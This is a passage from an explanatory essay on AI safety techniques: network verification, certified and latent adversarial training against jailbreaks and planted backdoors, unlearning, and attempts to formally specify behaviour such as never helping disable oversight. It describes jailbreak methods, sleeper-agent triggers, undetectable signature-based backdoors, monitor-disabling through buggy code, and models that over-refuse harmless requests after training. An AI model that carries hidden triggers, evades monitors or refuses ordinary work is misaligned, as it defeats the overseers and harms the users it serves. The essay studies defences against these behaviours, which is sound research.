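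Hybrid training produces networks that take more work to verify. Ladner and colleagues report that the 60 competition problems on which α,β-CROWN did poorly came from six networks trained with MTL-IBP. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of them, with 27 proofs and 11 counterexamples. SuperSimple, which never splits cases, also found 11 counterexamples but no proofs. These networks are easier to verify than adversarially trained ones, but still hard.

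The difficulty also makes it hard to say which network is better. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, α,β-CROWN certified 66.0% of test images on the standard network and ran out of time on another 6.6%. On a wider network, it certified 60.3% and ran out of time on 14.3%. If every unresolved image were robust, the wider network would be robust on more images, 74.6% compared with 72.6%. Across all six networks, the unresolved problems alone took about 35 days of computing time, at 1,000 seconds each.

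### Does slack make verification easy?

Christiano recognised in 2018 that verifying a large network might be too complex. He thought there was still hope if developers could train the model to be easier to verify and only needed to certify an "easy" property that the model satisfies with slack, meaning room to spare.

Slack makes a property easier to verify. In the original two-unit network, two interval bounds are enough to prove y ≤ 4, while proving y ≤ 2.5 requires splitting or a better relaxation. But the slack has to exceed the relaxation's error, which can reach hundreds in an ordinary network of only six layers. A property with plenty of slack could still be far from provable unless training also keeps the error small.

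We can examine the two parts of this hope separately using the results of Melis and colleagues. The table compares each certifiably trained network with its adversarially trained teacher, which has the same architecture. The third column shows the drop in standard accuracy, and the last shows the share of images on which attacks on the certifiably trained network failed but the verifier found no proof.

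| Benchmark | Radius | Standard accuracy lost (points) | Unattacked but unproved (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.1 | 0.2 | under 0.1 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 6.7 | 3.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 9.5 | 3.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 19.9 | 0.9 |

The last column supports the first part of the hope. Verification is NP-complete in the worst case, but training can produce networks for which the verifier settles nearly every image on which attacks fail. The third column shows that the loss from making a network certifiable varies widely. On handwritten digits at a radius of 0.1, the teacher already withstands attacks on 99% of images, and the loss is almost zero. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, robustness is harder for this kind of network. The teacher withstands attacks on only 42% of images, and the loss is a fifth of all test images. This pattern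 fits Christiano's argument well, but five comparisons on three datasets can't establish it, and the datasets differ in many ways besides slack.

Christiano suggested that a property might count as "easy" if a random model satisfies it, or if some model close to any given model does. It is not enough for a safe model to exist, since a classifier that gives every image the same label is perfectly robust but almost useless. Developers need a capable model that also has the property, and avoiding catastrophe may be easier in this respect than classifying images robustly. A classifier must change its answer somewhere between a cat and a dog, so robustness competes directly with its task, whereas most useful tasks don't require catastrophic behaviour. This is a reason to expect that training a model to avoid catastrophe would reduce its performance less, but nobody has measured the difference.

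The input sets are also different. A guarantee against catastrophe would have to cover every situation in which people use the model, whereas an image certificate covers only a tiny neighbourhood of one image, and at 2/255 about a third of the test images have no certificate. The closest equivalent in the competition is a group of control tasks whose specifications cover the entire permitted range of states of a physical system. α,β-CROWN settled all 12 of these problems, proving six and refuting six. So proofs over a whole operating range are possible, but these systems have only two to six state variables.

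A hidden trigger is the hardest test of the argument. A model that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048 still violates the property on that input, so it has no slack, however well it behaves elsewhere. No attack would find the trigger, but certified training could in principle remove it, because a sound bound over an input set that includes the trigger stays high until the bad behaviour is gone. The bound would also stay high if the relaxation were loose, and training to lower it would then sacrifice useful behaviour. The image experiments do not show which effect would dominate in a language model, which takes text as input and is far larger.

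## Training a language model against a relaxed adversary

Latent adversarial training (LAT) can target a hidden trigger even if developers don't know what the trigger is. Unlike certified training, it doesn't need a proven bound, and it already runs on models with billions of parameters. However, withstanding the adversary doesn't prove that a model is safe.

### The training loop

Developers choose a layer and split the model there into two functions. The function f turns a prompt x into that layer's activations, and g turns those activations into probabilities for the text that follows. For each harmful request, the developers need an acceptable completion c, usually a refusal, and an unacceptable completion r. They also need a set of ordinary requests. Each round of training has five steps.

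1. Run a harmful request through the early layers to obtain f(x).
2. Add a perturbation δ, and compute how a small change to each of its numbers would affect the output.
3. Move δ a short way in the direction that makes the output worse. If its length exceeds a radius ε, shrink it back to ε. Repeat, often 8 or 16 times.
4. Keep δ in place and adjust the weights so that the model prefers c to r.
5. Remove δ and adjust the weights so that the model still answers ordinary requests as before.

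In symbols, training looks for the weights that minimise

average over x of (max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ))) + λ × ordinary loss,

where L measures how badly the model behaves on a harmful request and λ sets the importance of ordinary behaviour. Gradient search only estimates the inner maximum, so training lowers the loss at the worst point found.

The adversary may be untargeted or targeted. An untargeted adversary only makes the acceptable completion less likely, and can succeed by making the model produce gibberish. A targeted adversary pushes the model towards a particular bad completion. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, introduced a targeted version in which the adversary and the model minimise mirror-image losses:

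adversary: −log P(r) − log(1 − P(c))

model: −log P(c) − log(1 − P(r)).

Both probabilities are for the perturbed activations. Suppose that each completion is a single word, and that before any perturbation the model gives the refusal a probability of 0.9 and the harmful word 0.01, for a loss of about 0.12. If the adversary finds a perturbation that changes these probabilities to 0.2 and 0.6, the loss rises to about 2.5, and training then updates the weights to reduce it.

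Sheshadri and colleagues tried two versions of the ordinary loss. The first trains the model on good answers to ordinary requests. The second penalises differences between the new model's predictions and the original model's, and it generally preserved performance better.

### Where to attack, and how hard

The choice of layer matters because an adversary that can freely alter the last layer can make the model output any word, and no training could prevent that. After some experimentation, Sheshadri and colleagues settled on four evenly spaced layers, each with its own radius. They altered activations only at prompt positions because the adversary and the model are scored on different completions.

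A common variant, called continuous adversarial training, perturbs the input embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens before the first layer. The model is usually trained to minimize log P(r) − log P(c), which can keep falling as P(r) shrinks, even when the harmful completion r is already very unlikely. Developers therefore often ignore the loss once it falls below a threshold. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), which uses LAT to stop models leaking information, similarly ignores tokens whose probability is already below about 0.7%.

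There is no standard radius. That paper uses 2 with 8 search steps, while *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses 6 with 16 steps. These figures are hard to compare because activations differ in size between models and layers. The stated radius also may not be what limits the adversary. Both papers use a step size of 0.001. If the optimiser changes each activation by about that much per step, 8 steps could move a token's 4,096 activations a distance of only about 0.5, so a radius of 2 per token would have no effect. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) sets the radius to infinity and limits the number of steps instead.

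A ball may also be the wrong shape, since activations vary much more in some directions than in others. In one experiment, Sheshadri and colleagues rescaled the space so the adversary could move further in the directions where activations vary more. Combined with a restriction on which weights could change, this rescaling reduced the damage to general ability but also made the training less effective.

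Most of the computation goes into the adversary's search. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) estimate that a search of 8 steps takes about two-thirds of the total. They found that the search could run on a copy of the model with a quarter of the units in its feed-forward layers removed, which saved about a fifth of the computation per training step. They tested only models that classify text.

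### The 2024 experiments

Sheshadri and colleagues tested targeted LAT on three problems, using models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The first was jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. The table shows how often attacks on Llama-3-8B succeeded. The last column gives the results for refusal training combined with perturbations to both the embeddings and later layers.

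| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Request rewritten by another model | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Start of the answer supplied | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Added text from gradient search (AutoPrompt) | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Added text from gradient search (GCG) | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples of compliance, plus GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

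The perturbations reduced the success rate of every attack that refusal training had not already stopped. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and it still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests. The researchers added latent and embedding perturbations together, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

On Llama-2-7B, the combined method did at least as well as R2D2 on all but one measure, with more than 700 times fewer passes through the model. R2D2 trains on attack text that a search finds token by token. Searching over continuous activations takes much less computation than searching over text, which is the main practical reason for relaxing the adversary.

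The second problem was backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. Javier Rando and colleagues had planted backdoors in five models, so that each would help with harmful requests when a secret phrase appeared. Sheshadri and colleagues tried to remove the backdoors without using the phrases. They knew roughly what the bad behaviour looked like and represented it with a separate collection of harmful text. They compared preference training, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another, with and without LAT. The table gives safety scores for four of the models, with higher scores meaning safer models.

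| Model | Trigger, before training | Trigger, preference training | Trigger, with LAT | No trigger, with LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| B | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| C | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| D | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

On the fifth model, preference training alone made the backdoor stronger. LAT worked far better and lowered MMLU accuracy by less than one percentage point. After LAT, the scores were still 1.1 to 3.9 points lower with the trigger than without it, so LAT seems to have greatly weakened the backdoors but not entirely removed them.

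Sheshadri and colleagues got encouraging results using LAT against "sleeper agents", models that behave well until they see a trigger. The results are encouraging because Hubinger and colleagues had earlier found that ordinary adversarial training could strengthen such a backdoor. But Sheshadri and colleagues go too far in suggesting that LAT solves the problem. The trainers knew what kind of harm to look for, and a targeted adversary needs some example of the bad behaviour as its target.

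The third problem was unlearning, or removing knowledge from a model. Training Zephyr-7B to be bad at predicting dangerous biology texts lowered its score on related questions from 62.5% to 37.4%. Adding LAT lowered it to 26.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers then retrained each model on two of the forbidden texts, up to 20 times. The scores rose to 63.0% without LAT and 55.4% with it. Across two unlearning methods and two subjects, this retraining recovered about 75% of the lost performance without LAT and 60% with it. Much of the knowledge had evidently remained in the weights after unlearning, even though ordinary questions no longer elicited it.

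### Why altered embeddings might protect against real text

Continuous adversarial training makes real text attacks less successful, even though the altered embeddings usually match no text. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, explain this with a much simpler model. Its prompt contains N worked examples of a linear rule, and it must apply the rule to a new case. An attacker can change the last M examples by up to ρ each. During training, the adversary instead changes the embedding of every example by up to ε. Fu and Wang prove that the expected error under attack is at most of the order of

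(1 + Mρ²/N²) × (sum of σᵢ⁴) / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) + a constant.

The σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches its input in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. A larger ε makes the first term smaller, so training against perturbed embeddings can protect against changes to the actual input.

The proof assumes a single attention layer without the usual nonlinearity, normally distributed data, particular starting weights, and embeddings with no more dimensions than the input. It also assumes that training fully minimises an upper bound on the adversarial loss, which is easier to analyse than the loss itself. Real language models satisfy none of these assumptions. Even in the simple setting, the singular values are those of the trained model and may change with ε.

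If the embedding matrix stays fixed and ε grows without limit, the trained model's prediction shrinks to zero for every prompt. No attack can then change the answer, but the model has stopped using its examples. This outcome is consistent with the theorem because the model's error is constant. The bound therefore explains how embedding perturbations can produce robustness, but does not show that the model remains useful.

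Fu and Wang tested a penalty that keeps the singular values close together, as the formula suggests. Ordinary continuous training had reduced the rate at which Vicuna-7B's answers beat a reference model's from 76.9% to 36.7%. With the penalty, the rate was 65.1%, but most attacks succeeded slightly more often. On Llama-3.1-8B, the penalty lowered the rate from 45.7% to 29.7%. Fu and Wang had also reduced the weight on the adversarial loss from 0.5 to 0.1, and this may explain most of the gain on Vicuna, since varying the strength of the penalty made little difference.

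### Harder examples and better prompts

Later methods try to make the adversary's examples count for more, or to start the search from better places. An average loss can hide a few bad failures. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, replace it with a reweighted loss, in a method called WARDEN. Apart from a term that limits the reweighting, the new loss is

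t × log(average of exp(L/t)).

Suppose four prompts have losses of 0, 0, 0 and 4. Their average is 1. The reweighted loss is about 1.16 when t = 10 and about 2.67 when t = 1. At t = 1, 95% of the training signal comes from the prompt with a loss of 4. WARDEN adjusts t during training. On Mistral-7B, it reduced the average success of four attacks from 44.1% to 20.6% for one form of continuous training. On Llama-3-8B, one version stopped every attack tested, but the share of simple harmless questions that the model answered fell from 100% to 65%. Reweighting also does not help with prompts missing from the training data.

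In *MixAT*, Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) addressed part of that gap by combining text attacks with embedding perturbations. In about half of the training batches, they rewrote a harmful request more persuasively and then searched around the embeddings of the rewritten version. They tested each model with several attacks and counted a request as a failure if any of them succeeded. On Qwen2.5-32B, the failure rate was 82.5% after ordinary continuous training and 7.5% after mixed training. But the model's compliance with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones fell from 98.8% to 47.2%, not much better than the 42.0% after ordinary continuous training.

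The mixed method also depends on generating new attacks as the model changes during training. When Dékány and colleagues instead generated all the attacks in advance against the original Llama-3-8B, the failure rate was 52.5%, compared with 25% when they generated them during training.

Hu and colleagues argue that adversarial training has two sources of error. It can fail to find the worst perturbation around a training prompt, and it can fail to include the right prompts, which a better search around the existing prompts can't fix. Their strongest attack wrote natural-looking requests using a diffusion language model, which can fill in a missing prompt when given an answer. They tested seven versions of Llama-3-8B on 100 harmful behaviours, and the table gives the results for five of those versions.

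| Training | Best of four other attacks | Any attack, including natural-looking prompts | Compliance with harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99% | 100% | 66% |
| Continuous | 13% | 88% | 46% |
| LAT | 15% | 94% | 44% |
| Mixed, with GCG | 4% | 77% | 46% |
| Generated prompts plus continuous | 8% | 36% | 46% |

If the tests had left out the natural-looking prompts, all the trained models in the table would have looked fairly safe. The last row shows Hu and colleagues' method, which adds generated prompts to the training data and then perturbs their embeddings. Both parts were necessary. A model trained on the generated prompts without perturbations failed on 88% of behaviours, mainly because of an attack that tries many random variations of a request. The 36% figure probably makes the method look safer than it is, because the researchers generated the training prompts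 and the strongest attack with the same technique.

### How much usefulness is lost

How much usefulness a model loses from LAT depends heavily on what researchers measure and how they tune the training. In *Latent Personality Alignment* (Le, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026), LAT again lowered Llama-3-8B's MMLU score by only about two points, but it cut the model's score on school mathematics problems from 75.4% to 45.8%. Sheshadri and colleagues had reported no mathematics results for the same kind of model, so it may have lost much of its reasoning ability even though they found only small losses on knowledge and conversation.

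The two groups also got different results for Llama-2-7B. On a test of conversation quality scored from 0 to 1, both measured about 0.63 for the original model. After LAT, Sheshadri and colleagues measured 0.59, while Le and colleagues measured 0.19. The reason for the difference is unclear.

Dékány and colleagues also had trouble with LAT. On Zephyr-7B, one version left 97.5% of harmful requests vulnerable to at least one attack. Another reduced this to 52.5%, but the model's MMLU score fell from 56.2% to 22.9%, which is worse than guessing. For Llama-3-8B, the model released by Sheshadri and colleagues failed on 40% of requests, but one that Dékány and colleagues trained with the released code failed on 67.5%. Sheshadri and colleagues had warned that LAT is hard to configure. These results suggest that anyone using LAT should test the finished model thoroughly and not rely on published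 averages.

### Testing the finished model

A low failure rate against the training adversary is weak evidence of robustness, because gradient search can miss failures, and training can't correct the ones it misses. The search can stall where small changes have no effect, as it did on the two-unit network when both hidden units were off.

Random restarts help if the failure is easy enough to hit. Suppose it occurs whenever one activation, which the adversary can move anywhere between −1 and 1, exceeds 0.9. Each restart has a 5% chance of landing there, so 20 restarts would find the failure about 64% of the time. But if ten activations all had to exceed 0.9 at once, random restarts would almost never find it. A search limited to a radius of 0.8 would also miss the failure, however many restarts it used. Evaluators should therefore try several radii, many starting points, and more search steps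 than the trainers used, and check whether the failure rate keeps rising.

Attacks on real inputs are better evidence, particularly if they work differently from the training adversary. Dékány and colleagues measured a failure rate of 15% for their mixed method with GCG on Llama-3-8B. Hu and colleagues, who added the attack with natural-looking prompts, measured 77%. The harmful requests and the criteria for success also differed, but most of the increase came from the new attack, since the other four each succeeded on at most 4% of behaviours. Some evaluations also use few requests. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues used 40, as did Dékány and colleagues. Even if an attack fails on all 40, its true success rate could plausibly be as high as 7%.

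The choice of automatic grader can change an attack's measured success rate as much as the defence does. Rewriting requests with another model succeeded on 8.9% of attempts against the original Llama-3-8B according to one grader, and on 54.0% according to another. Sheshadri and colleagues found broadly the same ranking of methods with both graders. But neither percentage is a reliable estimate of absolute risk, so people should read at least a sample of the answers.

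Safety tests also need to be paired with tests of usefulness. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 benchmarks, frameworks and surveys of jailbreaks, and found that 20 evaluated attacks solely by how often they succeeded. A model that always gives safe but uninformative answers gets an excellent score on that measure. A fair comparison would report how often the same version of a model refuses harmless requests, how well it reasons, and how often attacks on it succeed.

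Researchers could test whether LAT can find failures the trainers don't know about by planting some in a model. One team would plant several kinds of hidden behaviour, a second would apply LAT without knowing the triggers or the behaviours, and the first would then test the trained models with the real triggers. The backdoor experiment by Sheshadri and colleagues came close to this, since another team had planted the backdoors and the trainers did not use the triggers, but the trainers knew the general type of bad behaviour. Withholding that information too would make the test much harder and more relevant to a model whose failures nobody has catalogued. Even then, success would be good evidence only about failures similar to the planted ones.

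### Why use it anyway

The strongest reason to use latent adversarial training (LAT) is that it can train a model against behaviour triggered by an input nobody can construct, such as the factors of RSA-2048. This would work only if the activations that signal the trigger were at a layer the adversary could alter, were within the chosen radius, and could be found by gradient search.

LAT is also cheap enough to use on models with billions of parameters. Dékány and colleagues report that applying it to Llama-3-8B took 85 minutes on one graphics processor, at an estimated cost of about $7, and that a 14-billion-parameter model cost about $11. By contrast, networks trained to have provable bounds usually have a few million parameters. Published tests of LAT have used models far smaller than the best current ones, so its effect on those is uncertain. However, the basic procedure needs only gradients,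 and the compute it requires grows with the compute needed to run the model.

There is some evidence that LAT can suppress failures its users never listed. Le and colleagues trained models on just 66 statements about personality, such as "I choose words with care", and no examples of harmful requests. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) describes the same approach, in which the adversary pushes the model to agree with undesirable statements and training teaches it to resist. On Llama-3-8B, the success rate fell from 27% to 0% for GCG, and from 26% to 6% for an attack in which another model repeatedly rewrites the request. The mathematics score fell by less than two points. When Le and colleagues reversed the desired answers, the rewriting attack succeeded 38% of the time, more often than on the original model, so the content of the statements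 mattered as well as the perturbations.

The effect was much weaker on Llama-2-7B, where GCG succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 40% before training. A version of the method tuned for robustness reduced this to 16%, but lowered the model's score on ordinary requests from 78% to 60%. The personality-trained Llama-3 model also refused 97.3% of a set of harmless requests designed to look harmful, so some of its apparent caution may be a tendency to refuse anything that looks suspicious.

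## Writing catastrophic behaviour as a property that can be checked

A verifier needs an input set and a property of the output, both written as mathematics. For an image classifier, each takes about a line to write. Developers might also want to prove that a language model never helps anyone disable oversight, meaning the monitoring and shutdown systems that let people control an AI.

A language model takes in a list of tokens and scores every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's score, the more likely it is to come next. The model builds an answer by adding one token to the text, then running again on the longer text. A checkable property therefore has to refer to these scores, to activations inside the model, or to something developers attach to the model.

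### Four candidate properties

Each property in the table would have to hold for every prompt x in the input set. The developers choose the thresholds m, t and δ.

| Candidate | Property |
|---|---|
| First-token margin | score of "Sorry" − score of "Sure" ≥ m |
| Harm classifier | harm score of the model's answer ≤ t |
| Internal probe | p·f(x) ≤ t, where f(x) is one layer's activations and p a list of weights |
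| Effects in the world | probability that the answer leads to disabled oversight ≤ δ |

The first-token margin looks most like the specifications that verifiers already handle, with "Sorry" as the right label and "Sure" as a wrong one. A proof would show that "Sorry" outscores "Sure" at the start of every answer, but not that the model refuses, because a third token, such as "First", could outscore both. Ruling that out is possible but tedious, since it takes one inequality for every other token in the vocabulary.

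Chatbots also usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities. At the standard temperature of 1, a margin of m means that "Sure" is at most e^−m times as likely as "Sorry". For a margin of 10, this ratio is about 1 in 22,000, so a model that received a million such requests could begin with "Sure" about 45 times.

A bigger omission is that the property ignores every token after the first. An answer that begins "Sorry to hear the monitor is causing trouble. To switch it off, ..." satisfies it. The opening does matter a great deal, since the original Llama-3-8B was much more likely to comply in Sheshadri and colleagues' tests when it was given the start of a compliant answer. But this also suggests that a model may readily comply once something gets it past the opening. Hardly any token is harmful by itself, so developers can't fix this by adding a similar margin for each later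 token and need something that judges the whole answer.

A harm classifier can turn catastrophic behaviour into a property that can be checked. It is a second network, trained on examples that people have labelled, that scores how harmful each answer is. A proof would establish that no prompt in the input set leads to an answer scoring above a threshold t. If the classifier misses one kind of harmful answer, such as help with disabling oversight, the model can still give that kind of answer even when the proof is valid.

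Training a model against the classifier can make the classifier's mistakes matter more. Suppose there are 100 ways to help someone disable a monitor, the classifier recognises 99 of them, and the model uses all 100 equally often. The classifier then catches 99% of the harmful answers. If developers train the model until they can prove that it never produces a flagged answer, any help it still gives must take the one form that the classifier misses, so the classifier catches none of it.

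This is a case of Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), a proposal for AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees, warns that a stand-in for harm may have to be highly accurate to remain reliable under strong optimisation. It adds that harm is a vague concept and that people disagree about some cases. It may be unclear, for instance, whether explaining how a published monitoring system works counts as helping to disable it. The labels that people give the classifier will settle that question even if nobody considered it.

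An internal probe is a small function that researchers train to detect a concept in a model's activations. Here the probe would be a weighted sum of activations that tends to be high when the model is working against its overseers. This is probably the most convenient option to verify, because the sum is linear in the activations and the verifier can ignore every later layer. A proof would establish that the sum never exceeds a threshold t. How relevant that proof is to oversight depends on how reliably the probe detects the model working against its overseers.

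One good reason to look inside the model is that whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on many facts about the world. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore consider requiring that a model never give advice it "believes" to be harmful. Checking this needs a reliable way to extract beliefs from a network, which they consider difficult for models whose workings nobody understands. Mishra and colleagues found that a model may also produce the same behaviour with different activations, so a probe could miss it. Christiano worried in 2018 that developers who repeatedly find failures by inspecting a model and then train them away might remove exactly the failures they can understand and leave the rest.

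The last candidate, a specification about the outcomes of a system's outputs, comes closest to what people care about. Dalrymple and colleagues distinguish it from a specification about the outputs themselves. An outcome specification needs a world model, which is a mathematical description of what would happen after each possible output. A proof would then show that the AI is safe in the world the model describes.

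Differences between the world model and the real world can add up quickly. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the AI satisfies the specification in the model for n steps. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that the AI will then satisfy it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For a thousand steps, this bound is about 37% if ε is one in a thousand and 99.9% if ε is one in a million. Someone has to estimate ε from experience, so the guarantee depends on the accuracy of that estimate.

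Even a world made entirely of software is hard to model for this purpose. In a comment on Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), a critique of proof-based AI safety, one reader imagines a program that sends ordinary requests to an internet database server and accidentally triggers an unknown bug. It is feasible, at least in principle, to prove that a program does what its author wants, but proving that it breaks nothing elsewhere requires a description of every way other systems can break. A language model could similarly disable a monitor by writing ordinary-looking code that triggers an unknown bug.

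Some researchers have tried to define acceptance of oversight directly. *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility* summarises two papers that were due to appear at a conference in January 2026. One proves that aligning an AI to "all human values" is intractable. The other gives guarantees for corrigibility (roughly, accepting correction and shutdown) and bounds the probability of failure when the AI learns or plans imperfectly. This is an advance on having no definition, but the guarantees concern an AI with a particular kind of objective, and developers would still have to show that a trained language model has such an objective.

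In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young argues that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental, not just practical, partly on the grounds that even simplified forms of a system checking its own meaning are NP-complete. That result alone should not be too discouraging, because verifying ReLU networks is also NP-complete and verifiers still solve many practical problems.

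### The input set

"Every prompt of 20 tokens" is a precise input set. Twenty tokens is about 15 words of English, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the set contains 100,000^20, or 10^100, prompts. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) note in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a sound verifier that can only run the model and look at its answers would, in the worst case, have to try essentially all of them.

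A robustness certificate covers only the neighbourhood of one input. For text, that might be every prompt that differs from a given prompt in at most one token. For a 20-token prompt, this neighbourhood contains about 2 million prompts, so covering the whole input set would take at least 5 × 10^93 certificates. If each certificate allowed any five tokens to change, it would cover about 1.6 × 10^29 prompts, but covering the whole set would still take more than 10^70 certificates.

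These numbers don't rule out a proof, because a verifier that analyses the network's internals can cover many inputs at once. The proof for the two-unit network covered infinitely many inputs in three cases. Similarly, a single box could contain the embedding of every token at all 20 positions, covering all 10^100 prompts. But almost none of the points in the box would correspond to a prompt, and the bound over the box would probably be far too loose to be useful.

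The input set for the first-token margin should contain all requests for help with disabling oversight, in any language or disguise, and nothing else. "Every prompt" is the wrong set here too, because a model that refused every prompt would be useless. Defining the right set is about as hard as defining a harmful answer. The text of a prompt may not even contain enough information to decide whether it belongs in the set. An engineer replacing a faulty monitor and a saboteur could type the same question, and the specification would have to treat them alike unless it also covered who was asking.

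Agarwal and colleagues conclude that practical verification needs input sets with a compact formal description. For example, developers could write a template such as "How do I [switch off / bypass / delete] the [monitor / log / alarm]?", which generates nine prompts. Larger templates could generate billions. A proof for the template would cover every prompt it generates, but not the same requests phrased in words the template doesn't include.

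Some inputs in the input set violate the property but cannot be found by any practical search. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* generalises the RSA-2048 example to any trigger that is easier to recognise than to construct. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) makes the idea precise using digital signatures, which anyone can check with a public key but only the holder of a secret key can feasibly produce. A backdoor that responds only to a valid signature is therefore undetectable to people who can only run the model. A search over inputs would miss it, though a latent search might imitate its effect. A sound verifier could not prove the property, because it is false, and could not feasibly find a counterexample, because that would require factoring RSA-2048 or forging a signature. It could only answer "unknown". That answer would be a useful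 warning if the verifier usually succeeded on similar models without a backdoor, but not if it answered "unknown" for every large language model.

### Christiano's three answers and Shah's objections

Christiano admitted in 2018 that the specification problem looked impossible to fix at first sight. He then suggested three ways around it, all of which assume an overseer considerably smarter than the model being trained. Such an overseer could plausibly recognise a catastrophe from a prompt and an answer, without a written definition. The aim is then to train a model that never gives an answer this overseer would judge catastrophic.

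Christiano's first answer is to train a model of the overseer and use it as the specification. This is much like the harm classifier, but developers would need the overseer model only during verification, so it could be far slower than the deployed model. It might take an hour to assess an answer that the deployed model must give in a second. Verification could then turn a slow, reliable model into a fast, reliable one. He acknowledges that this moves the problem to the overseer model, which might be wrong.

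The second answer, amplification, is meant to deal with that. If developers already trust a model of some simple process, such as a person answering easy questions, they could combine many uses of that model into a stronger overseer, which they would trust because they trust its parts. They could then verify a more capable model against this overseer, amplify the new model in turn, and repeat, with each round providing the specification for the next.

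The first round has no earlier round to rely on. Christiano suggested limiting this round to a small range of questions, using weaker models for which guarantees are easier, or replacing the person with a simple, explicit set of reasoning rules. Any of these might work, but a mistake in the first round would carry over into every later specification, and the later proofs would not reveal it.

The third answer is "verification" without specification, in which a catastrophe checker evaluates a relaxed adversary's proposals. Developers would not have to write the property by hand, but they would still need a way to decide whether behaviour is catastrophic. ARC's later plan to estimate how often a model causes catastrophe also needs this, in the form of a mathematically well-defined function, however slow and impractical, that scores the model's outputs or perhaps states of the world.

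Christiano thought that none of the three was satisfactory alone, but together they made him optimistic that verification could be useful. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, was more doubtful in the comments. Shah thought that the need for a specification seemed to rule verification out unless developers combined it with other methods, because nobody can write down a good specification of what people want. Using verification to pass guarantees from one model to the next seemed possible in theory, but it would take a great deal of resources. Most verification methods rely on fast, unlimited access to the specification, and consulting a careful overseer is slow. Someone would also have to generalise from a few of the overseer's judgements to every possible input.

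Christiano replied that if a specification takes somewhat more compute to run than the model, it should increase the compute needed for verification only somewhat. Shah accepted this but also worried that a worst-case guarantee might need orders of magnitude more queries than training does, and that the ratio might get worse as the environment becomes more complex. Christiano answered with the argument from slack, saying it wasn't clear that this would happen when the property was easy to satisfy and the task itself was hard. Shah agreed that the worry did not always apply and so was not a clear obstruction.

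Shah may have conceded too much. Verifiers that use convex relaxations attach the specification to the end of the network and bound the two together, rather than checking it one input at a time. If the specification is a large overseer model, it adds many more layers to bound, and the error in a bound can grow quickly with depth. A specification that takes twice as long to run could therefore be much more than twice as hard to verify. Christiano's reply also assumes that the specification exists as a program. If the real overseer is a group of people, developers have to train a model of them first, and Shah's original objection applies to that model.

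### Proving things about outputs instead of the model

A wider dispute about proof-based AI safety began with proposals that mostly avoid proving anything about a language model. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that mathematical proof is the only way to guarantee control of artificial general intelligence, because even a superintelligent system can't do what is provably impossible. They would use AI to discover useful algorithms, rewrite them as ordinary software that carries a proof of its compliance, and build hardware that can run only such software. They expect that most of this software will not be neural networks, whose inner workings seem too messy to verify.

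Humans would keep control of the specifications, with help from AI. Tegmark and Omohundro put off complex requirements such as "don't drive humanity extinct" and start with easier ones. For example, it is quite easy to specify formally that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which both of them co-wrote with Dalrymple and others, generalizes this into a framework with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The guarantee can be a proof that the system never violates the specification, or a bound on the probability that it does. The verifier can check the whole AI system or just its output. In the second case, an untrusted model proposes an action with a proof that the action is safe, and a simple program called a gatekeeper checks the proof before allowing the action.

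A gatekeeper largely removes the problem of the input set because it checks one proposed action at a time, so nobody has to prove anything about all 10^100 prompts. A hidden trigger also matters less, because the gatekeeper checks the resulting action like any other. The gatekeeper still needs a property to check, and most of the dispute is about that property and the world model behind it.

Dickson argues that proofs are about symbols, not the world. Engineers used a verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but the tool showed only that the software was free of certain internal faults, not that the landing would succeed. Mars missions have historically failed about half the time, and by one analysis software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would leave most of the risk. Dickson also asks how a customer could know that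 the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes.

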